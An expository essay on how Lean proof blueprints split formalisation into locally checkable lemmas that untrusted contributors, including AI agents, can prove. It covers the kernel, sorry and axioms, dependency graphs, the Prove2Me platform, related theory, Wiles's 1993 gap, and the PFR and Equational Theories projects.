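# Local checking of proof steps: how Lean blueprints accept work from untrusted contributors, and whether the method transfers

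## Proof assistants and blueprints

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a proof written, along with its definitions and statements, in a formal language. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean. Writing statements and proofs in such a language, which is called formalisation, is laborious, so large projects divide the work. The organisers write a plan called a blueprint, which splits the proof into lemmas (small statements on the way to the main theorem), and anyone can prove a lemma in Lean and send it in. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, likens the mathematician in charge to a program manager. He told the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that one person lays out the structure, and then "people all around the world contribute to it and fill the holes." The organisers need not know or trust these people. In 2026 some of the contributors are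 AI agents.

### A theorem, its proof and the kernel

The *Introduction* to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* has a theorem that fits on one line:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

`easy` is the theorem's name, which later proofs can cite. The statement, 2 + 2 = 4, is between the colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=` and is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. This is enough because both sides of the equation compute to the same number. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking the theorem means checking that `rfl` has the type `2 + 2 = 4`. The check would fail if the statement were `2 + 2 = 5`.

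Lean's kernel does this checking. Few real proofs are as short as `rfl`, and authors mostly write them with tactics, commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify" that build the expression. Tactics are complicated programs and have bugs. The Lean reference manual explains that those bugs do not threaten correctness, because every tactic has to produce an expression in Lean's core language and the kernel checks that expression whatever its origin. The kernel likewise rejects a bad proof submitted by a careless or dishonest author.

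All this depends on the kernel, so its developers keep it small. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists its contents as operations for handling expressions, working out their types, deciding when two of them are equal by computation, and checking the definitions of new types. An earlier edition of the Lean manual traces the small kernel to the start of the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, when de Moura wanted a kernel that other people could reimplement. Several independent kernels can then check the same proof, which matters if a contributor is looking for a bug to exploit.

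Here is the same statement with its proof missing:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry
```

Lean accepts this too, with a warning. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet, and other proofs can cite `easy` exactly as before. The textbook uses `sorry` to close Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, and Lean would accept the same placeholder for a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5.

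`sorry` uses an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This axiom, named `sorryAx`, can prove any statement. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three other axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one makes related objects equal when a construction merges them, and one is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any nonempty collection. Users can add more, but *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether the additions are consistent. It gives an example in which a false statement is declared as an axiom and used to prove 2 = 5 in the next line. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those inherited from other theorems it cites. The list includes `sorryAx` if a `sorry` remains in the theorem's proof or in anything it depends on.

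Most projects build on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics formalised in Lean. By September 2022 it had more than 250 contributors and almost a million lines of code (Massot, van Doorn and Nash, 2022, *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion*). Mathlib changes while projects are using it. Its definition of convexity changed several times while Massot, van Doorn and Nash were working, and they had to adjust their code on several occasions.

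A project keeps its Lean files in a repository, a shared folder that records every change, usually on the website GitHub. A contributor submits new work as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can read, discuss and merge into the main version. Projects commonly also set up a server that automatically compiles the project with the change included and reports any errors.

### What a blueprint contains

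A blueprint reads like a mathematics paper with unusually short steps. Its authors write it in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language of mathematics, and add a few tags that tie the text to the Lean code. The standard tool is leanblueprint, by the mathematician Patrick Massot, which turns the tagged text into a web page, a PDF and a diagram. A small case, adapted from an example by Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, is the theorem that the order of addition does not matter:

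```
\begin{theorem}\label{add-comm}
  \lean{MyNat.add_comm}
  \uses{nat, nat-add}
  For all natural numbers a and b, a + b = b + a.
\end{theorem}
\begin{proof}
  \uses{zero-add, succ-add}
  Induction on b.
\end{proof}
```

The `\lean` tag gives the name of the theorem in the Lean code. The `checkdecls` command fails if any of these names does not exist. Instructions for contributors on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) give an example in which the check reports that `MeasureTheory.maximal_ineqd` is missing, and the contributor has to correct the name or import the file that contains it.

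The `\uses` tag occurs twice, each time with a list of dependencies. One list contains the definitions needed to write the statement in Lean, namely the natural numbers and addition. The other contains two lemmas that the proof also needs, that 0 + a = a and that (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. The tool draws the dependency graph from these lists. Rectangles stand for definitions and ellipses for lemmas and theorems, with an arrow from each item to whatever needs it (Watkins 2025, *Proof assistants (part 2)*).

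The colours in the graph tell a visitor what there is to do. The border of a node is about the statement and the filling is about the proof. The default colours are in Massot's documentation, on PyPI's *Lean blueprints* page, and the addition theorem would pass through them like this:

1. The organisers have not yet worked out the text, and mark the node as not ready. Its border is orange.
2. The text is ready and Lean has definitions of number and addition. The border turns blue: somebody can now state the theorem in Lean.
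3. A contributor writes the statement, with `sorry` for a proof, and adds the tag `\leanok` to the theorem. The border turns green.
4. Lean has statements of the two lemmas, even if their proofs are still missing. The filling turns blue: somebody can now prove the theorem.
5. A contributor replaces the `sorry` with a proof that cites the two lemmas, and adds `\leanok` to the proof. The filling turns light green.
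6. Others finish both lemmas and everything beneath them. The filling turns dark green.

The order of the last two steps lets strangers work at the same time. The person who proves the addition theorem does not have to wait for the person who proves the second lemma, or know that anybody is working on it. Light green means only that the theorem's own proof is finished, and the theorem could still rest on a lemma that turns out to be false. In January 2024, Massot added the darker shade for nodes whose dependencies are all complete as well (Massot 2024, *blueprint changes*).

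### From Flyspeck to the Liquid Tensor Experiment

The method is older than Lean. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls is denser than the familiar pyramid of cannonballs. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit, and the full proof came out only in 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recounts that Hales had already announced, at a meeting in Baltimore in January 2003, a project called Flyspeck to check the whole argument with proof assistants instead of referees. The project mainly used the proof assistant HOL Light, with a part in Isabelle.

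The plan for Flyspeck grew into a book, *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. (Zhu and colleagues credit the term "blueprint" to Massot's tool, but Hales's subtitle is earlier.) Hales reworked the 1998 proof for the book. He broke the argument into largely independent sections and used a new way of cutting up space, introduced by Christian Marchal in 2007, that allowed a much shorter text. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales writes that he asked each week whether it would help more to revise the mathematics or to formalise what was there, and that until shortly before the end the answer was always to revise. A large part of the work was evidently dividing the proof into good lemmas, which no proof checker did for him.

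The definitions and lemma statements served as the specification, so once they were written, a formal proof of any lemma advanced the project, regardless of who wrote it or how. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh worked in their own styles, and one collection of tactics had Vietnamese names. This freedom led to duplication, and at one point the project contained three subtly different libraries for handling lists: HOL Light's own, one imported from Isabelle and one from a third proof assistant, Coq. The proof was finished in 2014. It ran to about half a million lines and took an estimated 20 years of work. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities needs some 5,000 hours of processor time.

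Massot made leanblueprint in 2020 for a smaller project with Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash. They set out to formalise a general theorem in differential topology that implies Stephen Smale's result that a sphere can be turned inside out smoothly if its surface may pass through itself. They wanted to show that proof assistants could handle this kind of geometry, not only algebra.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a harder test of the tool. The mathematician Peter Scholze had a new theorem whose proof was so intricate that he was not entirely sure of it. Johan Commelin, who would lead the formalisation, worried about spending two years on it only to hear that everyone had believed Scholze anyway. So, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, Commelin asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze did so in a blog post on 5 December 2020. According to the Lean prover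 community's *lean liquid* repository, the first half of the formalisation, the proof of a key technical theorem, was finished on 28 May 2021 and the second half on 14 July 2022.

Besides saving time, the blueprint let contributors choose the parts that suited them without needing to understand the big picture, according to slides about the project from the Topos Institute (2022). The graph tracked progress, and the proof checker gave what the slides call "insurance" that everything fits together. A pen-and-paper proof lacks this check, so a collaborator who does not understand the argument is a risk to it.

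Later projects adopted the tool, including formalisations of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, and PyPI's *Rocq blueprints* page describes a version for another proof assistant. A blueprint also makes it easy to add many contributors at short notice. Volunteers with a few hours to spare at weekends had been working slowly through one for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation held a workshop for 57 young researchers, and participants cleared the remaining goals in five eight-hour days. Alex Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, completed the last step.

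### Two copies of one plan

One weakness of a blueprint is that it states everything twice, once in LaTeX and once in Lean. The earlier Flyspeck project had the same problem. Hales's team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY for a small fact about right triangles, and put it in both the book and the formal proof so that they could find the lemma again after either text had changed. Hales reports that keeping the two aligned still took considerable effort.

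With leanblueprint, people type the dependencies and the `\leanok` tags by hand, and the tool does not compare them with the proofs. Zhu and colleagues found mismatches between the blueprints and the Lean code when they converted five large projects to a new format. In a project on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series, the blueprint contained a theorem that the proof never used, because the Lean code relied on a related one. A blueprint for Brownian motion lacked some arrows, so a lemma that was used appeared unused. Other nodes were not marked as already in Mathlib. These errors do not make a Lean proof wrong, but they mislead people who use the graph to decide what to work on.

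Their remedy, a tool called LeanArchitect, generates much of the blueprint from the code. The author attaches a label and a description in ordinary mathematical prose to a Lean theorem. LeanArchitect then follows the names in the statement and proof to find the dependencies, looks for `sorry` to find the status, and writes the LaTeX tags. The prime number theorem project switched to it in January 2026, after about a day of conversion work. The automatic dependency arrows soon exposed a different kind of mistake. The mathematician Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of one lemma did not depend on any of the surrounding lemmas. Lean had accepted the proof, but the lemma's statement was not the intended one.

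Massot had resisted this approach. When Kontorovich and Ian Jauslin offered an earlier tool that kept the LaTeX inside the Lean files, Massot replied that the community preferred a separate text, so that people who know no Lean could write and maintain blueprints. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Commelin also wanted an explicit, hand-written source for the dependencies, and Mario Carneiro asked whether one could have both. Having both seems right, since someone has to write down what a proof is expected to need before there is any code, and the finished code then shows what it did need. LeanArchitect allows both, though nodes with no Lean counterpart must still be maintained by hand.

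Lean's developers are moving in the same direction. With leanprover's *Verso Blueprint*, authors can write the whole document inside Lean, and the tool tracks progress by analysing the code. The roadmap of the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit behind Lean, includes turning this prototype into an everyday tool by February 2027.

Better tools of this kind can make the colours accurate, but there is a limit to what they can certify. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs AI agents on blueprint projects and keeps three records for each node. The first is the `\leanok` tags, which any person or agent can set. The second is whether Lean confirms that the code compiles without errors or `sorry`. The third is whether the Lean statement has the same meaning as the source, which human and AI reviewers judge.

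A machine can check a stranger's proof of one statement separately from the rest of the project. When do many such checks add up to a proof of the theorem people wanted? And can software, informal and scientific arguments, and policy analyses be divided in the same way, so that a reader could accept each part from anyone and still rely on the whole?

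## Local checkability: when checking every step checks the whole

A contributor who proves one lemma of a blueprint does not have to prove the lemmas it cites. Write S for the lemma's statement and C₁, …, Cₖ for the statements it cites. The contributor only has to show that S follows if the cited statements hold. In Lean, such a proof is an expression of the type

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ → S

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The expression works as a function: give it proofs of C₁ to Cₖ and it returns a proof of S. (Lean code normally cites a lemma by name instead of listing it as an assumption, but the effect is the same.) To check the expression, the kernel needs the statements, the definitions they use and the proof itself. It does not need proofs of C₁ to Cₖ.

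A proof is locally checkable if a checker can judge each step from its own content and the statements it cites, and if the whole proof is correct whenever every step passes and a few global conditions hold. These conditions are global because no single step contains enough information to settle them.

### From the parts to the whole

Take a finite dependency graph. Its root is the theorem people want, and its leaves are the nodes that cite no others. The root has a complete proof if four things are true:

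1. Every node passes its own check.
2. The graph has no cycles: nobody who follows citations from a node ever arrives back at it.
3. Every leaf has a proof from the accepted axioms alone.
4. Every statement that a node cites is the very statement that another node proves.

This follows by induction. A finite graph without cycles can always be ordered so that each node comes after everything it cites. Suppose every node before a given one has a complete proof. If the given node is a leaf, as the first node must be, it has a proof from the axioms. Otherwise it cites C₁ to Cₖ, which come earlier, so those exact statements already have complete proofs. The node's own proof is a function that turns proofs of C₁ to Cₖ into a proof of its statement S, and applying it to the existing proofs gives a complete proof of S. Repeating this argument for each node in order gives the root a complete proof.

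The argument holds regardless of who wrote the proofs or in what order. The induction runs from the leaves upwards, but people can start at the top, in the middle or in several places at once.

Each condition prevents a particular failure. If a node fails its check, everything that depends on it loses its support, but the rest of the graph is unaffected.

Cycles are harder to notice. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

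```
theorem lemma_a (h : 1 = 0) : 0 = 1 := h.symm
theorem lemma_b (h : 0 = 1) : 1 = 0 := h.symm
```

Both theorems are correct, because an equation can be reversed. But suppose a project treats the assumption `h` in each theorem as a citation of the other. Lemma A then proves 0 = 1 by citing lemma B, and lemma B proves 1 = 0 by citing lemma A. Both nodes pass, both citations match, and there are no leaves that could lack a proof, so the project accepts two false statements as proved.

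A bad leaf does similar damage. Its author may have left a `sorry` in it or added an axiom just to prove it. Checks of the nodes higher up will not reveal this, because each check takes the results its node cites as given.

The last condition fails when a lemma changes between its proof and its use. Suppose one node proves that a/a = 1 for every nonzero number a, and another cites it as "a/a = 1 for every number a". Both nodes pass, but Lean sets 0/0 to 0, so the second can prove that 0 = 1. A lemma can also change while its wording stays the same, because its meaning depends on its definitions. For example, a lemma about convex sets may not mean the same thing before and after one of Mathlib's changes to the definition of convexity.

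Lean enforces most of these conditions when it compiles a whole project together. A theorem can cite only what Lean has already accepted, which rules out circular citations. A citation by name retrieves the actual statement, and running `#print axioms` on the root exposes any unproved leaf. When nodes are checked separately, the conditions must be checked as well. Anthropic's AI agents worked that way on Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the recheck afterwards had to confirm that every proof matched its statement and used no axioms beyond the standard three and the statements declared as its citations, and that the graph was "acyclic and grounded".

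### Huang's sensitivity theorem in pieces

Those agents used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University where people and AI agents formalise mathematics together. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the platform's design using a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. The theorem settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, a long-standing question in computer science.

Huang's theorem is about the n-dimensional hypercube, whose points are the strings of n bits. Two points are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. For n = 3, the points are the corners of an ordinary cube, and neighbours are joined by an edge. Exactly half of the 2ⁿ points have an even number of 1s, and no two of these are neighbours. Huang proved that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 points, just one more than half, contains a point with at least √n neighbours in the set.

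The proof goes through a table of numbers, or matrix, that Huang builds up one dimension at a time (I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere):

```
A₁ = | 0  1 |        Aₙ = | Aₙ₋₁     I   |
     | 1  0 |             |  I     −Aₙ₋₁ |
```

On Prove2Me the theorem rests on four lemmas, three main ones and a small helper. They concern eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors:

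- The spectrum lemma: half of the eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n.
- The entries lemma, the helper: apart from the signs, Aₙ is the hypercube's table of neighbours, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair.
- Cauchy's interlace theorem: if you delete d rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching d columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (d + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. (The full theorem covers the other eigenvalues too.)
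- The degree lemma: if a symmetric matrix has only the entries −1, 0 and 1, and has 0 for every pair of points that are not neighbours, then some point has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

The parent theorem follows in a few lines. Choose any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 points and delete the rows and columns of the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 points from Aₙ. By Cauchy's theorem, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ. That eigenvalue is the last in the top half, so it equals √n by the spectrum lemma. The entries lemma shows that the remaining matrix meets the conditions of the degree lemma, which then gives a point with at least √n neighbours.

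This argument uses the four lemmas without relying on how they are proved. Conversely, somebody could prove the spectrum lemma without knowing what a hypercube is. Since Aₙ² = nI, every eigenvalue is √n or −√n, and since the diagonal of Aₙ sums to zero, there are equally many of each. The degree lemma needs a different proof, which takes an eigenvector for the matrix's largest eigenvalue and looks at the point where the vector's entry is largest in absolute value.

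Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs separate. Each theorem has a card with its statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`. A contributor submits a proof as a separate file, which must contain a theorem of exactly the same type and no `sorry` or new axiom of its own. A contributor can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation. The file can import other theorems from the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof with such imports a proof-sketch. The name is a little misleading, since Lean checks every line of the file and only the proofs of the imported theorems are missing.

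So the parent can have its proof while all four lemmas are still open. Each lemma becomes a separate task, and an agent can work on it without downloading or compiling the parent. A lemma can also have a proof-sketch, with further lemmas below it. Once all the imported lemmas have proofs, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved. This kind of rule also prevents circular proofs from being accepted, if the platform never marks a theorem as proved before the theorems it cites. Lemmas A and B above would both stay open forever, because neither could be marked first.

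Suppose the owner of the spectrum lemma could edit it after the parent had cited it, and restricted it to n ≥ 2. Once somebody proved the new version, the platform would mark the parent as proved, even though nothing supported the case n = 1. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making every published statement and proof-sketch permanent. They also tie each theorem to a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, so that the definitions it uses stay the same.

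The rule applied in the work on Huang's theorem. One agent wrote a proof-sketch that imported a statement called `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved that statement. The first agent left the old card unchanged and posted a new statement, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added the missing boundary condition and led to a complete proof of that branch. Mistakes stay in the library because published statements are permanent, so organisers can revise their statements in a private draft before publishing them.

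An ordinary blueprint project lets people edit statements and has Lean recompile everything that depends on them. This catches mismatches just as well, but it takes more computing as the project grows, and contributors who edit the same files interfere with each other's work.

### Random spot checks

Complexity theorists use a similar-sounding term, "probabilistically checkable proof", for something quite different: a proof that a computer can test by reading a few letters chosen at random. According to the PCP theorem, anyone with an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it in this form. The new version is at most polynomially longer, and the number of letters to read stays the same however long the proof is. The test always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects a supposed proof of a false statement with high probability, such as 99%.

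This works because the rewriting spreads any error over the whole text, where a spot check is likely to hit it. A blueprint doesn't spread errors this way. If one proof in a project of 30,000 lemmas is wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has one chance in 3,000 of finding it, so somebody has to check every node. The blueprint's advantage is that people can divide up the writing as well as the checking, whereas the rewriting in the PCP theorem starts from a finished proof.

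### Proofs spread over a network

A closer parallel comes from distributed computing, the study of networks of machines that work together. Each machine has information only about its neighbours, but together the machines must decide whether the whole network has some property. *Locally checkable proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) gives the example of checking whether a network is bipartite, meaning that it splits into two groups with links only between the groups. The machines cannot determine this from local information alone, because every machine in a large ring has two neighbours, but the ring is bipartite only if the number of machines is even.

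One extra bit per machine solves the problem. The bit colours the machine black or white, and each machine checks that its neighbours have the other colour. If the network is bipartite, some colouring passes every check. Otherwise, at least one machine rejects whatever the colouring, and a single rejection is enough to reject the network.

Other properties need far more information. In *Locally checkable proofs in distributed computing* (2016), Göös and Suomela showed that proving three colours are *not* enough to give neighbours different colours takes on the order of n²/log n bits per machine in a network of n machines. That is close to the n² or so bits needed to give each machine a complete map of the network, and a check that uses such a map is no longer local. *Reductions in local certification* (2025) uses this result to show that several other hard properties also need large certificates.

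Work in this field checks the network itself, whereas a blueprint's graph only records which lemmas cite which, and the mathematics is inside the nodes. Adding information is still useful for blueprints, because a cycle of citations can't be detected from any single lemma. Suppose each lemma has a number and may cite only lemmas with lower numbers. Each lemma can be checked against this rule separately, and no cycle can satisfy it, since the numbers would have to keep falling and still return to where they started. The order of theorems in a Lean file has the same effect.

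### Structured proofs for human readers

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, developed a similar method for people to use. He had been proving algorithms correct with lemmas written in the usual mix of prose and formulas. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he "couldn't keep track of what had and had not been proved". His remedy was to number the steps and give each one a short proof that names the facts it uses. If a step is doubtful, its proof becomes a numbered list of smaller steps.

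Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The proof shows that a function f with a positive derivative on an interval is increasing there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval. By the Mean Value Theorem, the derivative at some point between them equals the average slope from a to b. The slope is therefore positive, so f(b) > f(a).

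The proof looks complete, but Lamport could not justify its opening sentence, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b". Spivak's definition allows an interval with a single point, so there may be no such a and b. The proof should instead begin by saying that, by the definition of "increasing", it suffices to show f(b) > f(a) for any such pair, a step Spivak leaves to the reader. The proof also uses the Mean Value Theorem, which requires f to be continuous. Continuity follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier, which the proof does not cite. A mathematician fills in both points without noticing, but the book is for first-year students.

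Lamport also restricts which steps a proof may cite. Step 3.3.4 may use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, which may depend on an assumption that holds only inside step 2. This is the condition that a proof must cite exactly the statement that was proved, since a statement proved under an assumption is not the same as the statement alone.

A person still checks the proof, however, and decides when it has enough detail. Lamport once found an error in a well-known topology textbook by writing out its proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem in this style. Another mathematician later looked for the same error with a structured proof and missed it until he typed up his handwritten version to send to Lamport. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make it "possible, not inevitable" to eliminate errors. He had human readers in mind because he did not expect mathematicians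 to write completely formal proofs within the next 20 years.

### The gap in Wiles's 1993 proof

On 23 June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. The journal's editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months on his section with a colleague, Luc Illusie. When they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied what was missing. In late August Katz asked about another step, and Wiles could not supply the missing argument.

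In *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*, Rubin and Silverberg explain where the trouble was. Wiles had reduced the problem to showing that an algebraic object called a Selmer group is not too large. He planned to do this with an Euler system, a family of elements that fit together in a precise way, one for each of infinitely many sets of prime numbers. Matthias Flach had constructed the elements for sets with a single prime. Those limit the order of each element of the Selmer group but not the size of the group, so Wiles had to extend the construction. In December he announced that the calculation of the bound was "not yet complete as it stands".

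Rubin and Silverberg then had to work out which results depended on the missing calculation. Fermat's Last Theorem did, but another of Wiles's theorems did not, because its proof bounded the Selmer group with older methods. That theorem still gave infinitely many new examples of modular elliptic curves, the subject of the lectures. A dependency graph would have immediately shown which results were affected, without two specialists having to work it out from a prose proof.

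The repair took about a year. Anthropic recounts that Wiles worked on it alone and then with a former student, Richard Taylor, and nearly gave up before seeing that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. Faltings (1995) points out in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that their paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". In a blueprint, the faulty node would have stayed open, and the theorem above it would have had a new proof citing different lemmas.

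Mathematical prose always leaves steps out, so it can hide a gap like this. Most omissions are harmless, but one that nobody can fill looks the same on the page. Katz's last question probably seemed much like his earlier ones until Wiles tried to answer it. In Lean the author has to write either a proof or a visible `sorry`, which would have shown that a step was missing without depending on a reader as persistent as Katz. Formalization would not have helped Wiles repair the argument, and it was not a realistic option in 1993, when no proof assistant had a library with anything like the necessary mathematics.

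### The case for accepting work from strangers

The composition theorem is the core of a common argument that, because every step is checked, no contributor needs to be trusted. The argument has four premises.

1. The kernel accepts a proof only if the proof is valid. This could fail through a bug in the kernel (see *What must be trusted when the contributor is not*).
2. Contributors can influence the result only through the proofs they submit. They cannot tamper with the checking program, for example, or change the statement they were supposed to prove (see the same section).
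3. Somebody checks the global conditions on the finished graph. This is routine when Lean compiles the whole project together, and harder when agents have produced tens of thousands of separate pieces (see *AI agents as contributors*).
4. The root's formal statement, including its definitions, means what people think it means. No kernel can check this (see *Whether the formal statement says what was meant*).

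If the first three premises hold, the root has a valid proof, no matter who wrote the parts. If the fourth also holds, that proof is of the theorem people wanted. The fourth premise applies only to the root and its definitions, so an intermediate lemma that means something nobody intended does no harm if it has a proof and the root still follows from it. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they let agents add intermediate lemmas that no human reviews.

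Outside mathematics, the argument needs a fifth premise, that each step has a check with a definite yes-or-no answer. This premise is tested in the sections on software, informal arguments, scientific arguments and policy analyses. Many steps in ordinary reasoning are only probable, and a long series of them can lead to a conclusion that is probably false.

Even in mathematics, the argument for local checking assumes that the graph of lemmas already exists. Someone first has to find lemmas that are true, that together imply the theorem, and that are small enough to hand out to strangers.

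## How people divided the work in three Lean projects

Soon after Terence Tao and three colleagues proved a theorem in combinatorics, volunteers formalised the proof in three weeks. Tao spent much of November 2023 finding lemmas and wording them so that strangers could prove them. In the Equational Theories Project, which he launched in 2024, a program could list all the statements in advance. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has been leading a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London since 2024, and many of the statements he needs use concepts that nobody had yet defined in Lean.

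### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

Tao's theorem is about strings of n bits. To add two strings, add them position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For a set A of strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members, including a member plus itself. Compare two sets of four strings:

- {000, 001, 010, 011} has only four different sums, which are the same four strings.
- {000, 001, 010, 100} has seven.

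The first set is a subspace, because adding its members never leads outside it. The theorem is that any set with few sums is closely related to a subspace. According to the project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A cover A. Shifting a subspace means adding one fixed string to all its members. The bound grows as a power of K and does not depend on n.

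Yaël Dillies had the project running within 48 hours, and Tao began to fill in the blueprint on 15 November. In *Blueprint is starting!* (Tao 2023), he asked people who had worked on such projects for advice. Massot answered that the best way to attract help was to write the blueprint and state lemmas so that other people could fill in the proofs, as Tao was already doing. He warned that some statements would be slightly wrong, or correct but not quite what the proof needed, but said Tao could fix these later.

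Tao first wrote stubs containing little more than a lemma's name and a description, and volunteers could then help with the Lean statements as well as the proofs. They did not have to start at the bottom of the graph. For practice, Tao suggested an appendix of the paper that derives the theorem, in about a page, from a similar statement about entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. This derivation needed the entropy statement but not its proof. On 5 December Lean accepted the theorem with no `sorry` left.

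*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the volunteers avoided doing the same work twice. Tao posted lists of outstanding tasks on the Lean community's chat forum. Anyone could claim an open task by replying, and Tao wrote the person's name next to it, first come, first served. People who got stuck could give a task back. Buzzard recalled only one case of two people working on the same thing, but Tao spent a lot of time maintaining the lists.

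Tao (2023) estimated in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* that he had written only about 5% of the lines of code. He spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating the contributors. He found this encouraging because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being skilled Lean programmers, as long as they knew enough Lean to state the lemmas. He also admitted that he had repeatedly broken the project's code by using his administrator rights to skip the automatic checks. The volunteers' changes had to compile before anyone merged them.

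Many contributors proved their lemmas without understanding the whole argument, and some did not work in additive combinatorics, the theorem's field. One was a hobbyist who had found no other way to do mathematics since college. Floris van Doorn, who had worked with Massot on the sphere project, was impressed that an outsider could take a single lemma from the blueprint and formalise it without its context, and added that this was easy "at least for a Lean expert". So most of these outsiders were probably familiar with Lean, though not with the mathematics.

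The blueprint had to supply what contributors did not know. Tao came to see it as "Lean pseudocode", a program compiled by people rather than computers. Writing it requires more pedantry than writing a paper, but much less effort than learning to write Lean. Massot thought that a vague understanding of the mathematics slows a formalisation more than technical trouble with Lean does, and that a detailed blueprint helps by passing on the author's understanding.

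The most interesting mathematics was fairly easy to formalise, and the "obvious" steps took longest. For example, if three random variables are independent of each other, then so are any two of them. A paper would use this without comment, but Tao struggled to prove it in Lean. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on basic properties of entropy recalled in an appendix to the paper being formalised. Degenne explained that Mathlib covers whatever interests its contributors, so most projects begin by filling gaps. An organiser who plans tasks from the paper alone will therefore underestimate the work.

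The formalisation turned up only very minor typos in the paper. The blueprint had more errors, but they were easy to fix. Tao had sometimes left out standard hypotheses, such as measurability (a technical condition for assigning probabilities), and some dependencies were slightly wrong. A missing hypothesis tends to come to light when somebody tries to prove the lemma and can't, so the volunteers were also testing Tao's statements.

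### The Equational Theories Project

The next project had a very different shape. It is about operations that combine two elements of a set into one, written x ◇ y. A set with such an operation is a magma. The operation does not have to obey any rules, but it may satisfy laws such as these:

- The commutative law: x ◇ y = y ◇ x.
- The associative law: x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.
- The constant law: x ◇ y = z ◇ w, so every combination gives the same result.

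The project's goal was to determine which laws imply which others. The constant law implies the commutative law, because if all results are equal, then x ◇ y equals y ◇ x. The commutative law does not imply the associative law. For example, if x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the order of the two numbers does not matter, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Pairing each with every other gives 22,028,942 possible implications. The project began in September 2024, and by 14 April 2025 its contributors had proved or disproved every one in Lean, finding about 37% of them true.

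Only 10,657 of the roughly eight million true implications needed a direct proof. The rest followed from these in two ways. If law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C. An implication also stays true when the operation in both laws takes its two inputs in the opposite order.

The false implications needed counterexamples. One magma can refute many implications at once, because no law it satisfies can imply a law it breaks. Contributors searched every magma with two, three or four elements by computer and found that 524 of these magmas were enough to refute more than 13.6 million implications.

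This structure suited a large group of contributors, more than fifty in all, because each implication was a goal in itself. A contributor with a new idea could try it on thousands of implications and keep whatever worked. In a blueprint for a single theorem, a lemma that nobody can prove blocks every result that depends on it. Here, a second table, for finite magmas only, still had one unsolved question (and its mirror image) in December 2025, but this did not affect the other results. Since the problems ranged from trivial to very hard, people without graduate training in mathematics could take part, as could mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant.

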